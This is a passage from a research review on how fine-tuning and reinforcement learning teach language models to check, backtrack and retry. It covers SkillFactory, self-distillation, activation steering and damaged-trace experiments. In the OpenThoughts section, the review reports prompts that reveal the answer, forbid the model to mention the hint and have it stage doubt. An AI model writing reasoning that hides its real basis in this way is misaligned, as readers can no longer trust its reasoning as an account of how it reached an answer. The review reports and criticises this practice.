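Other work also found that fine-tuning on corrections does little by itself. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B corrected only 4% to 6% of their wrong answers after fine-tuning, whether 0% or 100% of the training examples turned a wrong answer into a right one. A low score at this stage need not hurt the final result. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), GRPO brought models nearly back to the level of those fine-tuned on clean data, even when all of their SFT examples contained faulty reasoning.

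One weakness of the comparison with RL alone is that it ran for only 150 steps. The unprimed Qwen that Park and colleagues trained learned to solve most four-number puzzles in a run more than ten times as long, so some of SkillFactory's lead could disappear with longer training. Sprague and colleagues point out, however, that longer training makes a model worse at other tasks.

### Tasks outside the training data

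They measured this drawback with ten tests that none of the models had trained on. Two ask for an English word made from scrambled letters (Letter Countdown), and two ask for a word made from the first letters of some of the words in a list. Four test multiplication of numbers with two to five digits. The last two are CommonsenseQA and GSM8K. The table gives the average score on all ten.

| Model | Before training | After RL alone | After SkillFactory SFT and RL |
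|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 26.9% | 27.0% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.8% | 32.9% | 54.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B (instruction-tuned) | 47.5% | 67.4% | 77.3% |

SkillFactory helps the Qwen models mostly by preventing the losses that RL alone causes. Nearly nine-tenths of the 1.5B model's lead over RL alone comes from multiplication. Before training, this model got 36.1% of three-digit multiplications right. RL alone cut that to 14.5%, whereas SkillFactory followed by RL left it at 38.0%. The 7B model fell from 80.7% to 5.7% on GSM8K after RL alone, but rose to 87.3% with SkillFactory. A drop that large on school-level problems may partly reflect how the model presents its answers, since its score on CommonsenseQA rose slightly.

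OLMo-3 is the only model for which SkillFactory clearly improved the average on unfamiliar tasks. RL alone raised that average by 20 points, and SkillFactory added another 10.

Two sample problems from the 1.5B model show how the taught format works on unfamiliar tasks. One is 756 × 322. The model trained with RL alone made one attempt and answered 249,480. The SkillFactory model made five attempts, getting 166,320, 54,472, 225,400 and 23,300 before the correct product, 243,432. It correctly rejected the first answer, but its reason was that the product should have been 245,992, which is also wrong. SkillFactory's filter would still have accepted this check as training data.

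The other problem is from GSM8K and asks what share of her free time on a weekend a girl spends playing soccer. The model trained with RL alone divided her 6 hours of soccer by the 24 hours in a day and answered 25%. The SkillFactory model divided by her 12 free hours and got the correct 50% on its first attempt. It confirmed this, solved the problem again, got the same answer and confirmed it again.

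### Which parts of the traces matter

Sprague and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and repeated the training with the 1.5B model.

| Version | Average on the ten tests | Three-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Complete SkillFactory | 32.0% | 39.3% |
| One prompt instead of four | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| No SFT, but a prompt that demonstrates the format during RL | 25.8% | 28.5% |
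| Attempts in any order, with any mixture of right and wrong | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| Attempts without checks | 23.3% | 14.0% |
| Starting model, no training | 28.7% | 39.8% |

Without checks, the traces are only strings of attempts, and the model trained on them did worse than with RL alone. So having the model try again is not enough. The ordering of attempts also matters, but the version of the traces that tested this changed two things at once. A trace could end in a wrong answer, and it could contain more wrong attempts than right ones. Either could teach the model to accept bad answers.

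The result for a single prompt is less certain. The starting model's score differed by 1.8 points between this set of tests (28.7%) and the earlier one (26.9%), mostly because its results on the word tasks changed, and a three-point gap between two versions is not much larger than that difference.

Demonstrating the format in the prompt did not replace SFT, just as prompting alone was not enough for the 8B model in BOLT.

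### How accurate the checks are

Sprague and colleagues also counted the answers and checks in the trained model's traces and used the F1 score to measure how reliable the verdicts were. F1 combines two rates. For the verdict "Incorrect", they are the share of such verdicts that are justified and the share of wrong answers that receive one. A perfect checker scores 1. The figures are for the 1.5B model after RL.

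| Task | Answers per trace | Checks per trace | F1, right answers | F1, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, three numbers | 1.59 | 1.24 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Countdown, four numbers | 2.34 | 7.13 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| GSM8K | 2.05 | 2.31 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Letter Countdown, four letters | 2.11 | 1.78 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Multiplication, three digits | 2.19 | 1.86 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Multiplication, five digits | 2.44 | 2.05 | 0.01 | 0.85 |

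They conclude that the checks are broadly effective, because the scores for wrong answers are high almost everywhere. But a high score in the last column is easy to get when most answers are wrong. If a share $w$ of the answers is wrong, a checker that rejects everything scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2w}{1+w}$$

If 70% of the answers are wrong, rejecting every answer would score 0.82, about what the model gets on three-digit multiplication. On five-digit multiplication, where almost every answer is wrong, rejecting everything would score close to 1, well above the model's 0.85. The model's checks are good on Countdown, where checking takes a little arithmetic, and much weaker on other tasks. Sprague and colleagues attribute some of the weak results to the size of the model, which is often unsure whether a string of letters is an English word.

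The counts also show that RL changed the format. In the training traces, every answer has exactly one check, and a trace averages about four answers. After RL, the model gives fewer than two answers on three-number puzzles, so it has dropped most of the repeated solving. On four-number puzzles, it writes about three checks per answer, which never happens in its training data.

### Mathematics and science questions

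Countdown suits SkillFactory because a small model solves only some of the puzzles, and a program can separate its correct attempts from its incorrect ones. For a harder test, Sprague and colleagues used OpenThoughts, a large collection of questions with traces written by the reasoning model QwQ. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to build traces for 1,000 or 10,000 questions, fine-tuned the model on those traces, and then ran RL on 10,000 other questions.

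| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPQA | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 53.8% | 5.4% | 33.5% | 59.1% | 38.0% |
| SkillFactory with 1,000 examples, then RL | 56.7% | 9.7% | 37.5% | 64.6% | 42.1% |
| SkillFactory with 10,000 examples, then RL | 57.9% | 7.3% | 35.2% | 61.9% | 40.6% |

SkillFactory beat RL alone on all four tests with either amount of data. The gains are smaller than on Countdown, and the 4.3-point gain on AIME is just over one of its 30 problems. Training on ten times as many examples gave a slightly lower average. Sprague and colleagues think the model learns the habits early, so further examples add nothing. They think distillation keeps improving with more data because the teacher also passes on knowledge and new strategies.

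### Extra thinking time

A model that can check and retry should be able to use more time. To test this, Sprague and colleagues let the 1.5B models write up to 4,096 tokens, the limit during RL. They then inserted text to prompt another attempt, which for SkillFactory was the tag that opens a new attempt, and let the models continue up to 8,192 tokens.

| Task | RL alone | RL alone, extra time | SkillFactory | SkillFactory, extra time |
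|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 13.8% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 22.8% |
| Multiplication | 24.6% | 31.4% | 35.2% | 36.6% |
| GSM8K | 68.3% | 68.8% | 67.7% | 66.1% |
| Letter Countdown | 12.0% | 11.9% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| All tasks | 24.2% | 26.3% | 28.7% | 29.7% |

The extra time helped SkillFactory on Countdown, where its checks are reliable, and slightly hurt it on GSM8K and Letter Countdown. Over all tasks, the model trained with RL alone gained more. Sprague and colleagues note that this RL-only model benefited most on multiplication, where the SkillFactory model was already retrying without being prompted. Some of the improvement also came from the new tag breaking models out of repetitive loops.

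The Countdown scores without extra time are lower here than in the main results. SkillFactory scores 17.5% instead of 25.1% and leads RL alone by 3.7 points instead of 9.3. The 4,096-token limit may explain some of the difference, but the size of SkillFactory's lead evidently depends on how the models are tested.

### How much of the data comes from the model?

Sprague and colleagues write that SkillFactory generates its data "entirely from the base model". For the Countdown experiments, this is true of the solutions and the checks, and no stronger model solved a puzzle. Other parts of the data come from elsewhere:

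- **The starting models.** All three had already learned to follow instructions, and a model fresh from pre-training might not follow the prompts for planning and judging. OLMo-3 had also gone through mid-training on data built around reasoning abilities.
- **The known answers.** They decide which attempts count as right, which checks survive and which attempt comes last. For Countdown, a program can supply this information, but for most questions somebody has to know the answer.
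- **The judging prompts.** The Countdown prompt shows one justified "Correct" and one justified "Incorrect", so the model imitates a form of checking that the researchers chose.
- **The linking phrases.** A language model wrote them from a few hand-written examples, and the researchers then selected and edited about 40 of them. These are the sentences in which the trace doubts itself and starts again.

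The researchers' program arranges separate pieces written by the model, and the retrying behaviour comes mostly from that arrangement. The model never had to decide on its own to reject an answer and try again.

The claim is weaker for the OpenThoughts experiments, where the reference answers came from the traces of QwQ, a stronger reasoning model. Many of the questions were also too hard for the 7B model, and Sprague and colleagues added prompts that reveal the answer, as in STaR's rationalisation. These prompts forbid the model to mention the hint and suggest that it write that something "does not feel right" before reasoning towards the hinted answer. Some of the doubts in these traces are therefore staged, since the model had already been given the answer.

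Even so, SkillFactory needs much less outside help than most of the alternatives. It requires questions with checkable answers, a few prompts and a list of phrases. A small model writes all 64 attempts and 256 checks for each Countdown puzzle.

### Other uses of a model's own mistakes

Mitra and Ulukus's method, Semantic Soft Bootstrapping, also starts from a mixture of right and wrong attempts, but leaves the wrong ones out of the training text. They had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answer each GSM8K question four times. If the attempts included both right and wrong answers, the model received one right attempt and one with the most common wrong answer. It then had to write a detailed solution that warns of likely errors without mentioning that it had seen any attempts. The researchers kept the solution only if its final answer was correct. Of 950 questions, 256 produced a usable example.

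The model then learns to write the same solution from the question alone. Ordinary SFT would train it to reproduce each token. Here it learns to match the probabilities that it assigned to all possible next tokens when it could see the two attempts. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the loss for a solution $\tilde r$ of $n$ tokens is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\Big(p(\cdot\mid q,\ \text{attempts},\ \tilde r_{<j})\;\Big\|\;p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,\ \tilde r_{<j})\Big)$$

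where $q$ is the question and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero if they are the same.

After 192 training steps, the model scored 55.4% on MATH-500, compared with 37.6% for the starting model and 44.8% for a version trained with GRPO on 2,000 GSM8K questions. On AIME 2024, the three models solved 4, 0 and 1 of the 30 problems, too few to mean much. An answer counts only if the model puts it in a box, so some of the gain may come from learning the format. Mitra and Ulukus don't report results for training on only the right attempt, so how much the wrong attempt helps is unknown. The answers did not get longer during training, and nothing in the method teaches a model to check an answer and try again.

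*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) is a closer relative of SkillFactory. Each of its first-stage training examples pairs a wrong attempt by the model with the model's own corrected version. This worked better than training on expert solutions or keeping only the model's correct answers, as STaR does. Asking the model to revise its answers raised its accuracy by 1.1 points before training and 5.0 points after. After training, the revisions were also shorter than the first attempts, which suggests that the model was repairing its answers rather than starting over. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) does something similar for models that carry out tasks in software. It returns a failed run to the moment just before its first error, adds a hint and lets the model continue. If the run succeeds, it becomes training data without the hint.

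Much of the work on self-distillation in 2026 uses another design, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the student writes an attempt from the question alone. A copy of the same model reads the question, the reference solution and the attempt, and the student is trained to match the copy's probabilities for each next token. This gives feedback on every token, whereas RL gives one score for the whole attempt. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) lists variants in which the copy is given a successful attempt or error messages instead of a reference solution.

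This design can remove the habits that SkillFactory tries to teach. The copy already has the answer, so it has no need to express doubt, and the student learns not to express it either. In *Purified OPSD* (2026), nearly all types of words that express doubt became rarer in Qwen3-8B's answers during this training. In a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, "Wait" became more than twice as common while other such words declined, which looks more like repetition than reflection. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) counted reflective words in Qwen3-4B's answers to competition problems and found that OPSD reduced them from 3.6 to 2.2 per answer. The whole drop came from AIME 2024, and the counts on the other two tests hardly changed.

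*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that suppressing expressions of doubt is associated with better results in some subjects, such as chemistry, and worse results in others.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) retested two of these methods against GRPO in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* The first, SDPO, shows the copy a successful attempt and the error messages from running the code. Its published gains in programming were measured on problems the model had trained on. When Adhinarta and colleagues held back half of the problems for testing, GRPO raised three models' scores on those problems by 2.6 to 4.9 points, while SDPO lowered them by 0.5 to 9.9. SDPO also narrowed the range of programs that the model wrote for each training problem. In the second method, OPSD, removing the reference solution barely changed the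 copy's probabilities. Most of the benefit came from running the copy, but not the student, in Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering.

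## Whether curated traces teach a skill or bring out one the model has

In the cases so far, the curated data may have given the models a behaviour they lacked, or the models could already check and backtrack and the data taught them when to do so. SkillFactory could support either reading, since the model wrote every attempt and check itself but had never put them in that order.

Prompts and other interventions that take less compute than training should be able to bring out a behaviour if the model already has it, and should fail if it doesn't. Researchers have tested this by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. This method, called steering, affects what the model writes without changing its weights.

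### Reflection without training

*From Emergence to Control* measured a reflection rate of 0.6% in the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers also took traces from a distilled version of the model, cut each one just before a "wait", and had the pretrained model continue, which it did with reflection in 18.6% of cases. The distilled model reflects in nearly all of its answers, so the pretrained model has some tendency to reflect but does so much less often, even with a strong cue.

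Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models*, tried to get long reasoning from pretrained models without further training. They collected 160 pairs of answers to the same questions. One answer in each pair was long, reflective and correct, and the other was short, unreflective and wrong. They ran both through a model and found the activations that differed most, more than half of which were in the last layer.

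While the model answers a new question, their system watches for sentences with at least five digits, which usually means a calculation. It starts the next sentence with "wait" and multiplies about 150 of the chosen activations, replacing each value $A$ with

$$A' = A\,\big(1+\alpha\,(a-b\log(t+c))\big)$$

Here $t$ is the number of tokens since "wait" and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the boost. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ match how these activations naturally rise and fade in the model, so the boost is strongest right after "wait" and then fades. The table shows the results for the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B.

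| Intervention | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 answers with reflective phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 45.0% | 30.3% | 10.2% |
| Insert "wait" only | 66.0% | 40.0% | 33.3% | 47.8% |
| Constant boost only | 69.2% | 45.0% | 33.3% | 11.4% |
| Insert "wait", constant boost | 66.4% | 47.5% | 31.3% | 45.4% |
| Insert "wait", fading boost | 72.0% | 57.5% | 35.9% | 49.4% |

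The full method did best on all three tests, which supports the idea that the model already has part of the ability, but the gains are small. The 12.5-point gain on AMC amounts to five problems, and an older model, Qwen2-7B, gained less than half a point on MATH-500. The answers also stayed short, growing from 328 tokens to 369 on MATH-500, while distilled models often write thousands. The last column is the least informative because it is a count of phrases such as "wait", which the system itself inserts.

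Zhao and colleagues also found that the most relevant activation stayed close to zero in the instruction-tuned version of the model. They suspect that training on many short answers had suppressed it. If so, curated traces may sometimes restore a behavior that earlier fine-tuning weakened.

### A signal that the starting model does not act on

Steering can also fail. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They had both models read the same reasoning traces and computed, for each model,

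$$v = \text{mean activation shortly before a backtrack} \;-\; \text{mean activation overall}$$

The best place to measure was 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack, usually near the start of the previous sentence. They then added $v$ to a model's activations while it generated text.

The vector from the pretrained Llama increased backtracking in the distilled model about as effectively as the distilled model's own vector did. The two vectors also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 would mean the same direction). But neither vector made the pretrained Llama backtrack at any strength tested. The pretrained model seems to represent something that tends to come before a change of course, and distillation connected this signal to the behaviour.

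This is the most direct evidence that a model can lack a behaviour even when steered towards it. It is consistent with BOLT, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could not reliably write long traces from example prompts. But Ward and colleagues studied only one pair of models and measured backtracking as the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". *From Emergence to Control* notes that pretrained models often mark reflection with other words, such as "Reconsider", which this measure would not count. The signal was also present in many places where no backtracking followed, so it can only be part of the mechanism.

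### When to use a behaviour

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to separate reasoning behaviours from the decision to use them. They used a trained model's activations to group the sentences in its traces into 5 to 15 kinds of step. For each kind, they found a direction in activation space that pushes the starting model towards writing that kind of step.

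Finally, they combined the two models. The starting model writes the answer and the trained model reads along. Wherever the two would choose different next tokens, the trained model's activations determine which kind of step is due, and the system steers the starting model towards it. The score of this hybrid shows how much of the improvement comes from timing:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{hybrid}-\text{starting model}}{\text{trained model}-\text{starting model}}$$

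The table gives some of the results on MATH-500. The trained models in the first two rows are from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, which was trained using RL with no SFT on reasoning traces.

| Starting model | Training | Starting score | Hybrid | Trained model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RL only | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL only | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
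| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SFT on reasoning traces, then RL (QwQ-32B) | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |

Average recovery across three sets of mathematics problems was about 76% for the four models trained with RL alone and 11% for the four distilled ones. With the RL models, the system steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. When it steered towards a random kind of step, recovery fell to between 20% and 28%, so choosing the right kind of step matters. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation also changes the behaviours.

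The three rows for Qwen2.5-32B make a good comparison because they share a starting model. Low recovery is harder to interpret than high recovery because, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, their way of finding directions may work less well for distilled models. All four RL models also started from Qwen2.5, which showed reasoning behaviours before RL in the Countdown experiments. Nobody has run this test on a model trained with RL alone from Llama, which showed few of these behaviours to begin with. It is also unknown how a model primed with a thousand Countdown examples would score.

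A model can acquire a behaviour without learning when it helps. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 tended to backtrack on factual questions, where it hurt, and to answer directly on questions such as 6 + 3 in base 7, where checking helped. The first few tokens of a trace largely determined whether the model backtracked or answered directly.

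### Which damage to a trace matters

Researchers have also studied what a model learns from traces by damaging them and checking whether training still works. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, then on damaged versions of the same data, including one that used traces with wrong answers instead. Each model's score is its average over four sets of mathematics problems.

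| Training traces | Average score | Change from starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7% | |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3% | +9.6 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% | +6.4 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% | +7.5 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% | +5.3 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% | −54.0 |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% | +6.3 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% | +0.5 |
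| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% | −3.2 |
| 67% of steps swapped for steps from other traces | 52.0% | −4.7 |
| All steps swapped for steps from other traces | 44.5% | −12.2 |

In experiments by Li, Cao and colleagues, the structure of a trace mattered more than the content of its steps. Shuffling two-thirds of the steps wiped out nearly the whole gain, while wrong answers reduced it by a third, as did removing the phrases. Their conclusion that content hardly matters is therefore too strong, although these smaller differences are noisy. Removing only a fifth of the phrases gave 62.3%, slightly worse than removing them all.

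The tolerance for bad arithmetic makes sense if the model already knows arithmetic and is learning something else from the traces. Gandhi and colleagues' results with wrong-answer priming data also fit this explanation. When every digit in the traces is random, the model learns to write random digits, and its earlier knowledge no longer helps.

Two further results suggest that the ability was within the starting model's reach. In the first, fine-tuning brought a model to about the score it could already get by answering 2 to 16 times and having a perfect checker pick the best answer. Models that gained little from extra attempts, such as Llama-3.1-8B on olympiad problems, also gained little from fine-tuning. In the second, Li, Cao and colleagues matched full fine-tuning while changing less than 5% of the parameters, using LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights.

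The traces still taught Qwen to use reflective phrases, which it did not do by itself. On MATH-500, the starting model averaged 0.00 reflective phrases per answer, and the model trained on undamaged traces averaged almost 42. Training on short solutions instead lowered the starting model's score from 84.8% to 70.4%.

A well-structured trace need not have as many branches as possible. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026; a different group from Li, Cao and colleagues) collected correct traces for the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems from two teachers, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek-R1 often jumps to a new idea without following the last one far, while gpt-oss-120b follows fewer ideas in more depth.

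All four students did better when trained on gpt-oss-120b's traces than on DeepSeek-R1's. The three Qwen models gained about 5 points on average over five tests, and Llama-3.1-8B gained 21 (50.5% against 29.5%). Neither longer training nor a larger token limit closed the gap. The students copied their teacher's reasoning pattern, and those trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces often got stuck in redundant branches. Removing the traces with the most frequent branching raised scores by an average of 3.6%.

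Li, Xi and colleagues also deleted steps at random. This badly hurt models trained on gpt-oss-120b's traces but barely affected those trained on DeepSeek-R1's, which means many of DeepSeek-R1's steps were unnecessary. Llama's much larger gap suggests that a model with fewer habits of its own depends more on the quality of its examples.

### What a count of "wait" measures

Much of this evidence relies on counting reflective phrases. In the shuffling experiment, the models trained on shuffled traces used even more of these phrases than the model trained on ordered traces, but their accuracy was about the same as the starting model's. More than 92% of their answers began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

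Ward and colleagues read sentences flagged by their count of "wait" and judged about 83% to be real backtracks. The count agreed less well with GPT-4o's labels, with an F1 score of 64%. That score fell to 54% when they steered the model strongly towards backtracking, so the count is least reliable in the experiments that most depend on it.

A model's use of words like "wait" can also have a different origin from its habit of backtracking. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" before any RL. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained from it with RL, wrote them more often, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracks how often "wait" appears through pre-training, mid-training and RL. Developers of the RL method DAPO had reported that "wait a moment" emerged during training,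 but *Inherited, Not Invented* concludes from the rates it measured that this was an isolated case.

### Distillation and self-training in chemistry

Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, distinguish between what a model gets from a teacher and what it gets from its own output. Their task is to predict the main product of a chemical reaction from its ingredients. The teacher, Kimi K3, wrote a trace for each of 40,000 reactions after seeing the known product. Two student models trained on these traces with SFT, then on their own correct traces, and finally with DPO on pairs of their own right and wrong answers.

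| Stage | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3.8-27B accuracy | Qwen3-8B traces with a backtracking phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.2% | 26.3% | 100% |
| SFT on the teacher's traces | 31.0% | 79.0% | 13% |
| SFT on its own correct traces | 38.9% | 79.3% | 14% |
| DPO on its own attempts | 42.8% | 79.6% | 15% |

The 8B model clearly learned something new from the teacher. Before that, it scored only 1% to 2% with worked examples in its prompt, and more than half of its valid answers copied the starting material. Self-training mostly made it more consistent. Between the first SFT and DPO, accuracy on a single try rose by about 13 points, but the share of reactions it solved at least once in nine tries rose by only about 4, from 63.8% to 67.9%. After the first SFT, taking the most common of nine answers gave 46.1% accuracy, higher than the final model's accuracy on a single try.

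The larger model had less to learn from the traces. Before training, it finished only 41% of its answers within the token limit, but 54% of those were right, so some of its rise to 79.0% came from learning to write shorter answers. After training, it outscored its teacher, which got 57.4% without being given the product. Self-training added no measurable gain because the model already solved most of the training reactions.

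Training on the traces also made the model backtrack less. The starting 8B model used a backtracking phrase in every trace. Only 11% of the teacher's traces contained one, and after SFT the student matched that rate. Like ASTRO's direct-solution control, the student became much more accurate without being taught to backtrack. The teacher may have backtracked so little because it could see the product, or because the prompt asked for a short trace with fixed headings.

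Aneesh and colleagues call their phrase count a surface measure and use it only to compare conditions. They fixed the list of phrases before the experiments but have not yet checked it against human labels. The list includes "instead of" and "rather than", which a chemist can easily write without switching to a different approach.

They also tried to bring reflection back. Prompting the 8B model to consider alternatives more than doubled its backtracking phrases, from 0.27 to 0.66 per 1,000 tokens, but did not improve its accuracy. When they told the model its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, it abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones, so it had not learned to judge which answers needed reconsidering.

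### Backtracking without text

A model may also revise its answer without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that passes its internal state through the same four layers repeatedly before it answers. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can see the answer it would give after each pass.

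Cui and Ye gave the model 260 multiple-choice questions, shuffled the options 25 times, and recorded its preferred answer over 30 passes. They counted a backtrack when one option led for at least three passes in a row and a different option later led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. For example, when asked how starfish are classified, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

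In 72% of backtracks, the option the model dropped was the wrong answer most similar in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but their three categories are all wrong answers, so a third is the better baseline. The observed rate is still well above that. The model also took 54% more passes to settle on an answer when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

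Accuracy was 34% higher when the model backtracked, and Cui and Ye take this as a sign that revising helps. Their data don't establish this, because they did not test whether accuracy falls when the model is prevented from switching. Only 52% of the switches ended on the right answer.

Huginn has an unusual design, and choosing among four options is much simpler than finding the wrong step in a long solution. But Huginn shows that a model can drop a wrong answer without examples of written backtracking to imitate, and counting backtracking phrases would have missed these reversals.

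## The data sources compared

Whether a trace teaches a model a new habit or brings out one it already had depends partly on how much of the trace the model wrote. The table lists methods in order of that share, from none to nearly all. The distillation row describes the experiment by Li, Cao and colleagues.

| Method | Writer of the steps | Source of the structure | Check on correctness | Model trained | Examples | Stage |
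|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream of Search | Twelve solver programs | The solvers' search order | None | New model, 250 million parameters | 500,000 | Training from scratch |
| Priming on Countdown | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Instructions naming the behaviours | None | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B | 1,000 per mixture | SFT before RL |
| Selected web text | Web authors, with Qwen-2.5-32B as rewriter | A classifier and the rewriting prompt | None | Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3 million tokens | Continued pre-training before RL |
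| Distillation | QwQ-32B-Preview | QwQ-32B-Preview | Known answers | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 4,618 | SFT |
| Long CoT Collection | GPT-4o | Outlines of o1's reasoning | Reference answers | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and 0.5B | 100,000 | SFT, then RL for the 0.5B model |
| BOLT, small models | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Ten example chains | Reward model, final solution only | Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | 220,000 | SFT before DPO |
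| ASTRO | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Tree search and fixed phrases | Answer key and eight votes by the writer | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 36,100 | SFT before RL |
| BOLT, large model | The trained model | Ten example chains | Reward model, final solution only | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 220,000 | SFT before DPO |
| SkillFactory | The trained model | A program and about 40 linking phrases | Known answers | Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, OLMo-3-7B | Traces from 4,000 puzzles | SFT before RL |
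| STaR | The trained model | The trained model, after about ten worked examples | Known answers | GPT-J | Every solved question, each round | Repeated SFT |

The methods differ in how much of the training data comes from the model being trained. In ASTRO, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct learned from text written by a newer model of the same size. BOLT's 70B model learned from its own text, but ten example chains gave it a pattern to follow and a reward model chose which traces to keep. SkillFactory's models wrote every attempt and check, but a program put them in order and added sentences of doubt between them.

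STaR is the only method here in which the trained model supplies both the steps and their order, and the only one that can't teach a habit the model never shows. To add such a habit, researchers need some source of structure besides the model's ordinary output, though a program that shuffles attempts can be enough.

Researchers also disagree about whether a model should check its own work. In *Marco-o1 v2*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built training data with tree search, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to write the reasoning steps and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write the reflections, because a model that has just made a mistake may repeat it when it checks. SkillFactory uses one model for both jobs and discards wrong verdicts by comparing them with known answers.

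### Several sources on one task

The published scores of these methods can't be compared directly, because the researchers used different models, problems and token limits. Only Sprague and colleagues tested several sources on the same task. They prepared Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in four ways using three-number Countdown puzzles, ran GRPO on each version, and compared the results with GRPO alone. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces for distillation.

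| Preparation | Writer of the traces | Harder Countdown, before RL | Harder Countdown, after RL | All tasks, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (RL alone) | | 1.9% | 15.8% | 31.9% |
| STaR | The trained model | 2.6% | 9.7% | 30.2% |
| BOLT-style | GPT-4o-mini | 0.5% | 13.7% | 33.0% |
| Distillation | DeepSeek-R1 | 11.7% | 21.2% | 35.9% |
| SkillFactory | The trained model | 2.8% | 25.1% | 35.7% |

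The harder Countdown puzzles have four to six numbers. The last column is an equally weighted average of six groups of tasks: harder Countdown, two kinds of word puzzle, multiplication, CommonsenseQA and GSM8K. It therefore differs from the average over ten individual tests outside Countdown.

SkillFactory did best on Countdown and tied with distillation over all tasks. Its Countdown lead over distillation comes from the four-number puzzles (42.1% against 31.4%) and the five-number ones (19.2% against 15.2%). Distillation was ahead on six-number puzzles, 17.0% to 13.9%.

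Distillation scored four times as high as SkillFactory before RL but lower after it. Sprague and colleagues conclude that a higher score after fine-tuning does not reliably lead to a higher score after RL. This fits the Countdown priming experiments, where examples with wrong answers worked as well as examples with right ones.

STaR is the most useful comparison for judging SkillFactory, because the same model wrote the training text in both, and only SkillFactory uses failed attempts and checks. After RL, SkillFactory led by more than 15 points on Countdown, while STaR did worse than no preparation. The result agrees with Cai and colleagues' finding that priming Qwen with perfect solutions hurts it. The two methods also prompt the model differently, so the failed attempts and checks may not explain the whole gap.

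### Why the BOLT row does not test BOLT

Sprague and colleagues call their second baseline BOLT but describe it as similar to the original method, and the differences are large:

- **The examples.** Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the ten chains, all for three-number Countdown puzzles. Its prompt demanded a plan, alternative paths, backtracking and verification. Pang and colleagues' ten examples in *BOLT* served as prompts for a broad mixture of questions.
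- **The data model.** GPT-4o-mini wrote the training traces, where BOLT used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.
- **The last stage.** GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards replaced DPO with a reward model.

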